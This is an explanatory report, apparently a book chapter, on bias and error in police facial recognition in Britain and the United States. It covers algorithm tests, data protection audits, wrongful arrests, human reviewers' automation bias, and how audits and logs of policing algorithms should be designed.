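Far more police investigations involve retrospective searches. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 a month against some 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches use an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with photographs of the same 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

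When the volunteer was in the database, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person is not in the database, some other face will still be the closest, and the match threshold determines whether the police see that wrong face as a possible match.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person suggested, all searches | Black women | Black men | Asian volunteers | White volunteers |
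|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

Even at the strictest setting, 0.90, the algorithm missed 17% of Black men who were in the database but only 1% of Asian men.

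A wrong suggestion affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the person police are trying to identify. The laboratory estimated the ethnicity and sex of the people wrongly suggested if the faces police searched for had the same mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be about 1% of the faces searched for but 9% of the wrong top suggestions. White men would be 69% of the faces searched for and 29% of the wrong top suggestions.

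The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". It and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to disclose the threshold police use. But the Home Office reported that at this threshold the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large. Real searches also use a database about a hundred times bigger than the test's, and often blurrier images, so the error rates in practice are probably worse.

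Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 possible matches to 3,500. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

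The forces' concern was reasonable, but the figures don't show how many good leads they lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points. A much steeper fall in practice could mean that most of the lost suggestions were wrong, or that genuine matches from poor CCTV images score too low to pass a strict threshold. Following a sample of the lost leads to the end of each investigation would show which explanation is right.

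Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025. The ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), since the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, wrote for their national association, the APCC, that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

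The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The police reissued their training and guidance. Separately, the laboratory tested an algorithm from the company Idemia for a planned national matching service, according to another Home Office *Summary* (2025).

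In November 2026, the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). They also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead. The last finding matters most, because the Home Office's main answer to the bias had been that trained staff check every result.

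By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the person arrested may never learn that a search was involved. Alvi Choudhury, the Southampton engineer arrested in January 2026, learned about the search only by complaining.

### What the data protection audits found

The ICO began with forces that had adopted facial recognition early and gave each audited use a rating.

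| Force | Use | Published | Assurance that the force complies with data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales and Gwent | Live and retrospective | August 2025 | High |
| Essex | Live | March 2026 | Reasonable |
| Essex | Retrospective | March 2026 | High |
| Leicestershire | Retrospective | March 2026 | Reasonable |

In South Wales and Gwent, the auditors found that trained staff reviewed the system's output and that officers had to show, in a formal application before each live deployment, that it was necessary and proportionate. The ICO warned that its good rating did not amount to approval for other forces to use the technology.

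Leicestershire began trialling retrospective searches in 2015. More than ten years later, its facial recognition policy still did not properly document its use of the country's main face database. The auditors told the force to cover searches of that database in the policy and to give its data protection staff technical training.

The Essex rating shows how little a governance audit can reveal about accuracy. The ICO rated live use "reasonable" while the force had suspended it over possible bias. The rating is defensible as a judgment of governance, because Essex had commissioned tests, found a problem and stopped. But the rating alone would not tell a reader that the system may miss half the people it is meant to find. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the technology or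 from the make-up of the watchlist.

The ICO published its summary of the audit series on 18 August 2026, some months after the spring date it had given Computer Weekly. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that compliance was inconsistent across the five audited forces. The ICO asked for clearer senior responsibility, better training, better records of where images come from and who receives them, and checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations in full or in part.

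Police forces can accept a recommendation more easily than they can carry it out. Similarly, far more American civilian oversight bodies reported that police executives listened to them than that executives acted. The ICO's figure also combines legal requirements with suggestions for good practice, and full acceptance with partial acceptance. A follow-up audit would have to check what the forces did.

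Live facial recognition complied better than retrospective searching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The most likely reasons are scale and visibility. Essex ran 77 live deployments in about a year, few enough for a senior officer to approve each one. Campaigners and journalists also watch the vans, which operate in public view. Retrospective searches happen at a desk, thousands of times a month, with images from phones, shops and social media. Two of the weaknesses the ICO listed, where images come from and how long forces keep them, concern retrospective searches in particular. In Essex, however, retrospective use got the higher rating.

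### The Metropolitan Police

London's force has used live facial recognition the longest, starting at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and has had the most varied scrutiny. It commissioned University of Essex academics, who attended six of its trials and published their report in July 2019. Only 8 of the 42 matches were correct, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019). The academics urged the force to stop its trials, but it attacked the findings and kept using the technology.

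In 2021 it obtained government funding for the National Physical Laboratory's test, and the laboratory later used the video and photographs from that test to assess the Corsight and Cognitec algorithms. These images may be the most useful result of the scrutiny, because British testers can now compare products on the same faces. But the findings on three products now depend on the same 401 people, only 60 of whom are Black women.

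Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, assessed British police use of facial recognition against legal and ethical standards. Unlike a laboratory tester, an auditor using these standards can find a deployment unacceptable even if the algorithm makes no mistakes.

In August 2025 the ICO named the Metropolitan Police, Essex and Leicestershire among the forces it would audit next. It published results for Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026, but not for the Met. On 20 November 2026 the Met announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld facial recognition. Big Brother Watch (2026) says the ICO's audit had not assessed that use. The Home Office announced that month that the government plans an independent watchdog for such technology, but police are adopting new uses faster than anyone audits them.

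### How the United States compares

American auditors know a lot about facial recognition algorithms but little about how police use them. NIST tests algorithms that companies submit, using large collections of photographs, and publishes the results. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that many produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often 10 to 100 times as many when comparing two photographs. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences, so the choice of product matters.

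NIST's tests are much larger than the National Physical Laboratory's, so they are better at detecting differences between groups, but they do not cover a particular department's threshold, database or cameras. The dispute in Essex shows how a force can misuse such results by treating a supplier's figures for an algorithm as evidence about its own operation.

Reviews of actual police use in the United States have mostly examined whether anyone knows what searches take place. Officials in Virginia and auditors for Congress both found gaps in the records. Neither review sampled searches to check how many matches were correct or what officers did with the wrong ones. Britain's inspectors came closer to doing this when they examined how investigators had handled matches.

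### What the arrest figures can show

Police usually defend facial recognition by counting arrests. Essex Police report more than 120 since August 2024. Wilding and Booth cite a Home Office figure of more than 1,300 in London between January 2024 and September 2025.

These figures show that the cameras find wanted people, some of them suspected of robbery or serious sexual offences, but not how many of those people police would soon have found anyway, for example by visiting their homes. An arrest for breaching a court order counts the same as one for rape. The figures also leave out whether the arrests led to charges and what the same officers would have achieved on other work.

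The arrest rate can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Essex Police made about one arrest for every 19,000 faces scanned before the pause, and about one for every 6,000 in the 22 deployments after it. The updated software may have been better, but the force may also have chosen busier places or put different people on the watchlist.

The Cambridge researchers also looked for a fall in crime, which would be a more convincing benefit than more arrests. They found no noticeable effect of the Essex deployments on crime, according to Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology. A van that spends a few hours in a town centre would probably have too small an effect to detect, so the result doesn't prove that the cameras prevent no crime. The arrests in Essex are evidence that the system can catch people, but not yet that it makes the county safer.

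## Can an officer's own check of the output prevent errors?

When tests showed that the algorithm behind Britain's national face database was biased, the Home Office replied that trained staff check every result. American police departments similarly assure the public that a match is "only a lead". If people reliably reject wrong matches, a flawed algorithm does much less harm.

### How the check should work

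NYPD policy requires four checks on a retrospective facial recognition search. A trained investigator compares each candidate with the image feature by feature, including the hairline, scars and tattoos, and may reject them all. If one appears to match, colleagues review it and a supervisor gives final approval. The detective then receives a report with a warning that the match is not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest, and must find other evidence before making one.

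An officer has much less time to check a live facial recognition alert than a retrospective match, because they have to compare two pictures before the person walks out of sight. But the officer can ask who the person is, so a false alert may end after a short conversation. A wrong retrospective match can lead to an arrest warrant before anyone has spoken to the suspect.

### Why Ben Green thinks the requirement backfires

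*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world that require people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Washington State goes further and allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

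Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Green therefore also argues that a requirement that doesn't work makes a faulty tool look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject, and that it lets vendors and managers blame the employee who accepted the output. The Home Office's reply about its biased algorithm fits the second claim well.

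Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would still allow algorithms and human checks. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human check works. It could use the tool only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. Under that rule, Essex Police would have needed its accuracy tests before it began regular deployments, instead of a year later. The weak point is that the agency writes its own justification, and Essex had repeated its supplier's claims without checking them.

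### How well people catch a wrong match

Even in good laboratory conditions, people get about 20% to 30% of comparisons between photographs of strangers wrong, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their experiment tested whether seeing a computer's answer helps. The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person, for two, five or ten seconds each. For each pair, they decided whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

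The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have scored 92.3% by agreeing with it every time, so they must have rejected many correct answers. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy by 31% to 45%, depending on the time limit, because people who had been right changed their minds. They switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time when they had been guessing, but only 7% of the time when they had called their answer definite.

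That experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a police reviewer. The photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look at them again. Six errors per person is also a small number.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied a different problem, that algorithms falsely match people who look alike. They showed 801 untrained volunteers false matches from four commercial algorithms at several thresholds, without telling them what the algorithm had decided. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter thresholds, and their success depended on which algorithm had made the mistake.

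A police force that raises its match threshold will therefore get fewer false matches, but the remaining ones will be harder for a person to spot. Any large search will still produce some. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, searching Britain's 19 million custody photographs for one face would produce about 19 false matches. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs at each setting, so police reviewers should do better on average than their volunteers did, although the volunteers also saw much clearer photographs than most security camera images.

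Police usually see a list of candidates, and the right person may not be on it. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the Italian police system, which always returns 50 faces. When the right person was missing from the list, the 180 participants still picked someone 28% of the time if the faces appeared in a grid, and about 40% of the time if they appeared singly or in fours. Participants had to memorise the face first, but they could also compare photographs side by side.

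In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people real surveillance images, each with three presumably innocent lookalikes from the internet. In one task, each lookalike had a randomly assigned confidence score, and 110 people picked one of the three as the criminal. Faces with higher scores seemed more similar to the criminal, but people were no more likely to pick them. In the other task, people most often picked the lookalike who had been randomly assigned a note about earlier convictions for similar crimes.

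The second result matters more for the police, because a custody photograph shows that the police have arrested the person before. However, the participants were members of the public, and only 14% of them passed the attention check. The study is better evidence that background details bias people than of the size of that bias.

Software designers can reduce some of these effects. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, found that people who saw only the system's yes-or-no answer tended to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. People who saw a similarity score were equally accurate without that bias.

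### From a grainy image to an arrest warrant

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which is suing the police on his behalf, describes the investigation in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match* (2026).

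| Stage | What happened | Where the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Police had grainy surveillance photographs of the suspect from November 2023 | Nobody ruled the images too poor to search |
| Search | A sheriff's office employee ran them through a statewide system, which returned Dillon as a possible match | Nobody rejected the lookalike |
| Line-up | Police showed Dillon's photograph to witnesses among similar ones, and they picked him | The witnesses' choice was not independent of the software's |
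| Other evidence | An employee called the suspect a "regular", Dillon said he had never been to the town, and licence plate readers had no trace of his car nearby | Police had three reasons to doubt the match and went ahead |
| Warrant | Police applied for an arrest warrant without mentioning those three facts | The court could not weigh evidence it never saw |

Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that the police deny arresting Dillon only because of facial recognition, saying that two witnesses had identified him. The ACLU mentions only one witness. On either account, the police had at least one witness identification besides the match, so a rule against relying "solely" on facial recognition would not have protected him.

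A line-up after a facial recognition search is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit out of six photographs 70% of the time. An innocent suspect whom police found by ordinary means should look no more like the culprit than the other five people do, so a witness who always picks someone would choose the suspect one time in six. If the chance that the suspect was guilty was 50% before the line-up, being picked raises it to 81%. But the software chooses people because they resemble the culprit. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt from 50% to only 54%.

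In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the photographs after learning about the match. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The NYPD says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, which could be true even in his case if the police had any other evidence.

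### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

The ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the United States by June 2026. Yu and Wessler had named 14 people in April, most of them Black. The fifteenth is probably a North Carolina man whose three months in jail had just come to light. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, reports at least nine by March 2026. The ACLU's list is more useful because it names each person, so others can check it. It is probably out of date, though, since it did not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque and whose lawsuit reached a first ruling in November.

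The true number of wrongful arrests from facial recognition is unknown because police rarely have to disclose that they used the technology, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Sometimes the arresting officers may not know it was used either. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her.

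Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, Nevada, also began with a match made by a casino's system rather than by the police (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR match*). Neither case would appear in a police department's own search log.

Wrongful arrests also come to light mainly when the person can prove an alibi and find a lawyer. Someone who was home alone at the time of the crime, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, is unlikely to be counted. Nobody knows how many correct arrests facial recognition has led to either, so the known cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

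### Do trained operators reject bad matches?

Supporters of the technology can reply that 15 known cases are few for a tool police have used for over a decade, and that operators probably reject many wrong matches that the public never hears about. The experiments mostly tested amateurs, and even amateurs caught some false matches.

Training helps only some people. In an older study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues found that passport officers who used such software daily did no better than students, and that participants made errors on more than half of the candidate lists for adults. Specialist facial examiners reliably do better than novices, according to Hua and colleagues, but Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches. A department that relies on trained staff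 should therefore be able to show how accurate they are, not just that they attended training.

Field data would be better evidence, but police publish little about rejected alerts. Essex officers did not act on 30 of the alerts they received after live deployments resumed in 2026. The company announcement that gave these figures claimed there were no false matches, so by its account the 30 were not errors that officers caught. Officers may have lost those people in the crowd or decided not to stop them.

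New York could produce a better figure for retrospective searches. Its policy requires a report to the detective whenever reviewers find no suitable candidate, so the department could publish how often that happens. It could also publish how many approved candidates turned out to be the wrong person. Both figures matter because reviewers who approve nearly everything, or who reject candidates at random, do little to prevent errors.

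### Which checks have evidence behind them?

A second reviewer helps if they judge the match independently. If two independent reviewers would each accept a given wrong match 30% of the time, both would accept it 9% of the time. If the second copies the first in half of all cases, both would accept it 19.5% of the time. Copying is a real risk. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people's judgments shifted towards the decision of an earlier reviewer, whom the researchers had invented and described as exceptionally good with faces. People who were good at recognising faces were just as easily swayed.

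The NYPD's peer review begins after a first investigator has chosen a candidate, so reviewers know a colleague's opinion. They would be more independent if they saw the whole candidate list but not the colleague's choice or any criminal records. Even then, two people may wrongly pick the same close lookalike, so 9% is optimistic.

Requiring corroboration has stronger support, provided the rule specifies what counts as corroboration. The common warning that a match must not be the sole basis for an arrest has repeatedly failed to prevent wrongful arrests. Police had received that warning in most of the known cases, according to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the state police.

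Detroit now has a stricter rule, under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020. Officers may not hold a line-up based only on a facial recognition lead, or request a warrant based only on such a lead and a line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into law. Under Detroit's rule, police would have needed independent evidence against Dillon, such as a record placing him or his car in the town. Checking for this takes little effort. According to Yu and Wessler, for four of the 14 people on their list, police apparently never asked whether the person could have been in the right city or state.

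Detroit's experience is encouraging but does not prove that the rule works. Searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), and the ACLU's April list includes no Detroit arrest after the settlement. But Detroit had only three known cases in the five years before the settlement. At that rate, two years without one would happen by chance about 30% of the time. Fewer searches would also mean fewer wrongful arrests even if each search was as risky as before. The drop in searches does suggest that police could do without many of the earlier ones.

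Courts may give police a stronger reason to corroborate matches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit against a detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the facts. The police department already had a rule that a match was only a lead, but the threat of damages may be more effective. However, the ruling concerns arrests based on a match alone, so a detective who also used a misleading line-up could argue that it doesn't apply.

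The evidence for making reviewers record a reason for each decision is indirect. The Kentucky judge saw "good reason" to think that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Detroit's settlement requires examiners to tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable, according to the ACLU of Michigan. A written reason lets a judge question the decision. It might also make a reviewer look more carefully, though none of the experiments above tested that.

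Whether a reviewer's written check prevents errors depends largely on when the reviewer writes it. Officers who control their own body cameras can avoid recording what would count against them, and a detective who explains a match after the arrest can likewise leave out any doubts. The software could instead withhold a candidate's name until the reviewer has entered the similarities and differences between the two faces.

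## How should an audit of a policing algorithm be designed?

Checking a single facial recognition match can prevent a wrongful arrest, but judging whether a tool is accurate, fair and worth using requires examining thousands of its outputs and what police did in response. Research on officers is a useful guide to designing such an audit, though some differences between software and officers change the design.

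### Where the comparison with officers stops

The lessons about officers still apply to the people who use the software. Officers decide whom to stop after an alert, and they may leave doubts and failures out of any record they control, so an audit needs records that don't depend on them. It also needs a comparison group, as a study of body-worn cameras does.

Scrutiny can deter an officer from misconduct, but software works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so an audit improves nothing until someone changes or withdraws the tool. But a good test also shows how the software works in everyday use, as long as the settings and conditions are the same.

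Auditors can rerun software on past cases, which they can't do with interviews conducted by probation officers. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called Oxrec to estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend. The formulas for the two groups had been swapped since 2018, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Government inspectors recalculated the scores and found that the service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations, according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026).

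A faulty formula affects everyone it scores, which can be many more people than one officer with poor judgement meets. The probation service used its system in about 44,000 cases a year, so a quarter would be some 11,000 people a year, if the two figures cover the same cases. Judges used the reports to help decide on sentences and early release. But a uniform error is easy to find. Anyone who had worked out a few scores by hand would probably have noticed the swapped formulas in 2018.

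A department can also test software before using it, and can stop using it immediately. The Dutch police phased out their crime forecasting tool, the Crime Anticipation System, from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. They had used it since 2015.

Secrecy makes software harder to audit. Purves, Davis and Gilbert write in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* that academics often cannot get access to these systems, and that very few studies have tested whether they prevent crime. An auditor can partly overcome this secrecy by running test cases through the software and recording the output, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory did with face algorithms from several companies.

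Such results go out of date when the vendor changes the product. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) found that the NEC software used by the London and South Wales forces recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist of 10,000 and made about one false alert per 6,000 faces. An earlier version had recognised about 72% and made one false alert per 1,000 faces, even with a shorter watchlist.

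### What published audit frameworks cover

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented a framework for auditing government algorithms, including their ethical aspects. The court then examined nine algorithms and reported in *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) that the police forecasting tool was one of three that failed basic requirements on several counts. The police had not checked the tool for bias, and they kept using it for another three and a half years.

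Evani Radiya-Dixit's audit, which outsiders can apply to British police, includes questions about the law, discrimination, human review and independent oversight. Radiya-Dixit applied it to three facial recognition trials, and none met minimum standards. The Metropolitan Police, for example, published no evaluation of racial or gender bias before its trials and no demographic figures on the arrests that followed. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) mentions another framework, for judging whether an intrusion on privacy is proportionate. That framework covers how the algorithm works, how people inspect its output and how they manage the data.

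These frameworks mostly check whether the right safeguards exist. This is a sensible place to start, because missing safeguards are easy to find and a good reason to stop. But an audit also has to measure results, because a force could have every policy in place and still use a tool that finds nobody.

Someone outside the department should choose which tools to audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems across 70 organisations. The police used the most, 23. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The auditors concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their own systems as low risk. If these organisations also decided what to audit, the most dangerous tools might never be examined.

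### What the log should record

In 2019 Buenos Aires connected its street cameras to a system meant for finding fugitives. A lawsuit revealed that police had used it to look up nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes at least 140 wrongful stops or arrests to this misuse and notes that the system had no logging or accuracy records. With a log of every search, an auditor could have found the misuse by comparing the names searched with the list of fugitives.

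The software should create log entries automatically, including for searches and alerts that led nowhere. Each entry below would let auditors answer a question that some past auditors could not.

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Who ran the search or received the alert, and why | Six of the nine Dutch organisations did not know which staff had access to their algorithm |
| Software version, match threshold and size of the watchlist or database | All three change the error rate |
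| Every candidate or prediction, with its score | Rejected matches show whether reviewers catch errors |
| The reviewer's decision and reasons | Reasons written after an arrest may leave out doubts |
| What officers did, even if they did nothing | Los Angeles could not link its list of offenders to the stops that followed |
| How the case ended | A match is only useful if it was correct and led somewhere |

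The threshold matters especially in Britain because no law specifies which one police must use, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. Two forces with the same software may therefore have very different error rates.

The outcome is probably the hardest entry to collect, because it comes months later and is often recorded in another database. Dutch police have no information on the results of 11,500 major criminal investigations that occupied more than 12,300 full-time staff, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *A serious case* (2026). A department could solve much of this problem by giving each search or alert a number that stays with the case through custody and court.

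Logging conflicts with privacy, because the best way to protect images of strangers' faces is to delete them. British Transport Police, who cover the railways, delete the images from a facial recognition alert within 24 hours and the camera footage after 31 days. An auditor who arrived six weeks later would have no images to check whether officers had judged the alerts correctly.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a written record of every alert without the face, and to store the images from a random sample of alerts for a few months, with access limited to the auditor. Volunteers can supply the rest of the evidence. In Mansfield's study, the police never had to put the volunteers on a live watchlist, because the laboratory checked the saved video against its own watchlist.

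### Which cases to review

An audit that examines only complaints and known mistakes will miss the errors nobody noticed. Wrongful arrests, for example, mostly come to light when the person has an alibi and a lawyer. Auditors should therefore also review cases chosen at random.

If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen searches and find that reviewers approved no wrong matches, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. In general, if they find no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Police in Britain run about 25,000 searches of the national face database each month, so an error rate of 1% would mean 250 approved wrong matches a month.

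Auditors should still review the worst known cases, because a random sample may contain none of them. *Policing's Information Problem* recommends "sentinel event review", in which investigators examine a serious failure to find out what went wrong at each stage, much as they would after a plane crash.

The 3/n rule also helps to judge claims of a perfect record. In November 2025 the Home Office tested live facial recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the system scanned about 7,500 faces with no false alerts. This is good evidence that the system met its target of at most one false alert per 1,000 faces, but the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,500.

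Testing for bias takes more people, because each group needs a large enough sample of its own. Even if the system made no errors, it would take about 3,000 independent passes by Black women to show that it gives false alerts for them less than once in 1,000 passes. The 60 Black women in the National Physical Laboratory's tests made only about 600 passes, although the laboratory partly made up for this by using a much longer watchlist than police use.

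Repeat walks past a facial recognition camera by the same person are not independent tests. In the Essex results, for example, one woman seemed to account for most of the false alerts. Recruiting more volunteers would therefore help more than asking the same ones to walk past again. Auditors should also decide in advance how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable, and count "no significant difference" as a pass only if the test was big enough to detect a difference of that size.

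Even a few errors can be informative. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts in a year, eight of them involving Black people, and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if 40% of the people who walked past the cameras were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about 1% of the time. The police may have used a different test, and the result depends on the share of passers-by who were Black, which an audit would have to estimate.

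### Why a rare error can still make most alerts wrong

A live facial recognition system can have a very low error rate, and about half of its alerts can still be wrong. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 20 and makes one false alert per 6,000 other faces, which is close to what Mansfield measured. Officers would receive 18 correct alerts and about 17 false ones.

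If only five people on the watchlist walk past, the number of false alerts stays the same, but the number of correct ones falls to four or five. With the same software, about four in five alerts would then be wrong, because the base rate (here, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist) has fallen.

In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police report much better results, with 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, or about one in 250,000. The table compares the two rates for a crowd of 100,000.

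| People on the watchlist who walk past | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong, at 1 false alert in 6,000 faces | Share wrong, at 1 in 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 48% | 2% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 79% | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The police figure, like the rate Essex Police claimed, counts only the false alerts that officers recognised, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. Stricter settings could also explain part of the gap, because Mansfield found no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 or above.

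Two recent London trials show how much the base rate matters. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, scanned more than 470,000 people over six months. The police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert. In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 people at railway stations, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000.

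The false alert rates in Croydon and at the London stations were almost identical, yet nearly all the alerts in Croydon seem to have been correct. The system at the stations had produced no correct alerts after scanning 330,000 faces, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). An audit should therefore report the share of alerts that were correct, known as precision, for each place where police use the tool. Radiya-Dixit recommends the same measure, because dividing false alerts by the number of people scanned makes almost any system look accurate in a large crowd.

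These figures don't show whether wanted people were absent from the stations or the cameras missed them. Mansfield found that the software recognised fewer people when the area in front of the camera was crowded, as station concourses often are. Sending volunteers through the stations would answer the question.

### What police did, and to whom

A system that made no mistakes could still burden some people more than others. More than half of London's live facial recognition deployments in 2024 took place in areas with above-average Black populations, according to research led by Green Party politician Zoë Garbett and cited by Computer Weekly. A laboratory test cannot detect this because it doesn't cover decisions about where to put the cameras. An audit should record who lives in or passes through each place, who gets stopped, how long the stop lasts and whether officers use force.

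An audit should report the benefits in the same detail. Of the 173 arrests in Croydon, 37 were for breaching court-imposed conditions, while others were for rape and kidnap.

Auditors should also record how long police had been looking for each person arrested. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than 20 years, so police would probably not have found her soon without the cameras. Comparing how quickly police find similar suspects in places with and without cameras would give a better estimate of how many arrests the cameras added.

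Outcome measures for crime forecasting should depend as little as possible on where police patrol. Emergency calls are a good candidate because, as Purves and colleagues point out, they come entirely from the public. A survey of residents could cover people who don't trust the police enough to call.

### Did police use the tool as described?

An audit of the software alone can miss the most important facts about its use, such as the fact that some Los Angeles districts ignored the points system behind their lists. Auditors therefore need to compare the official description with the logs and spend time with the officers who receive the output.

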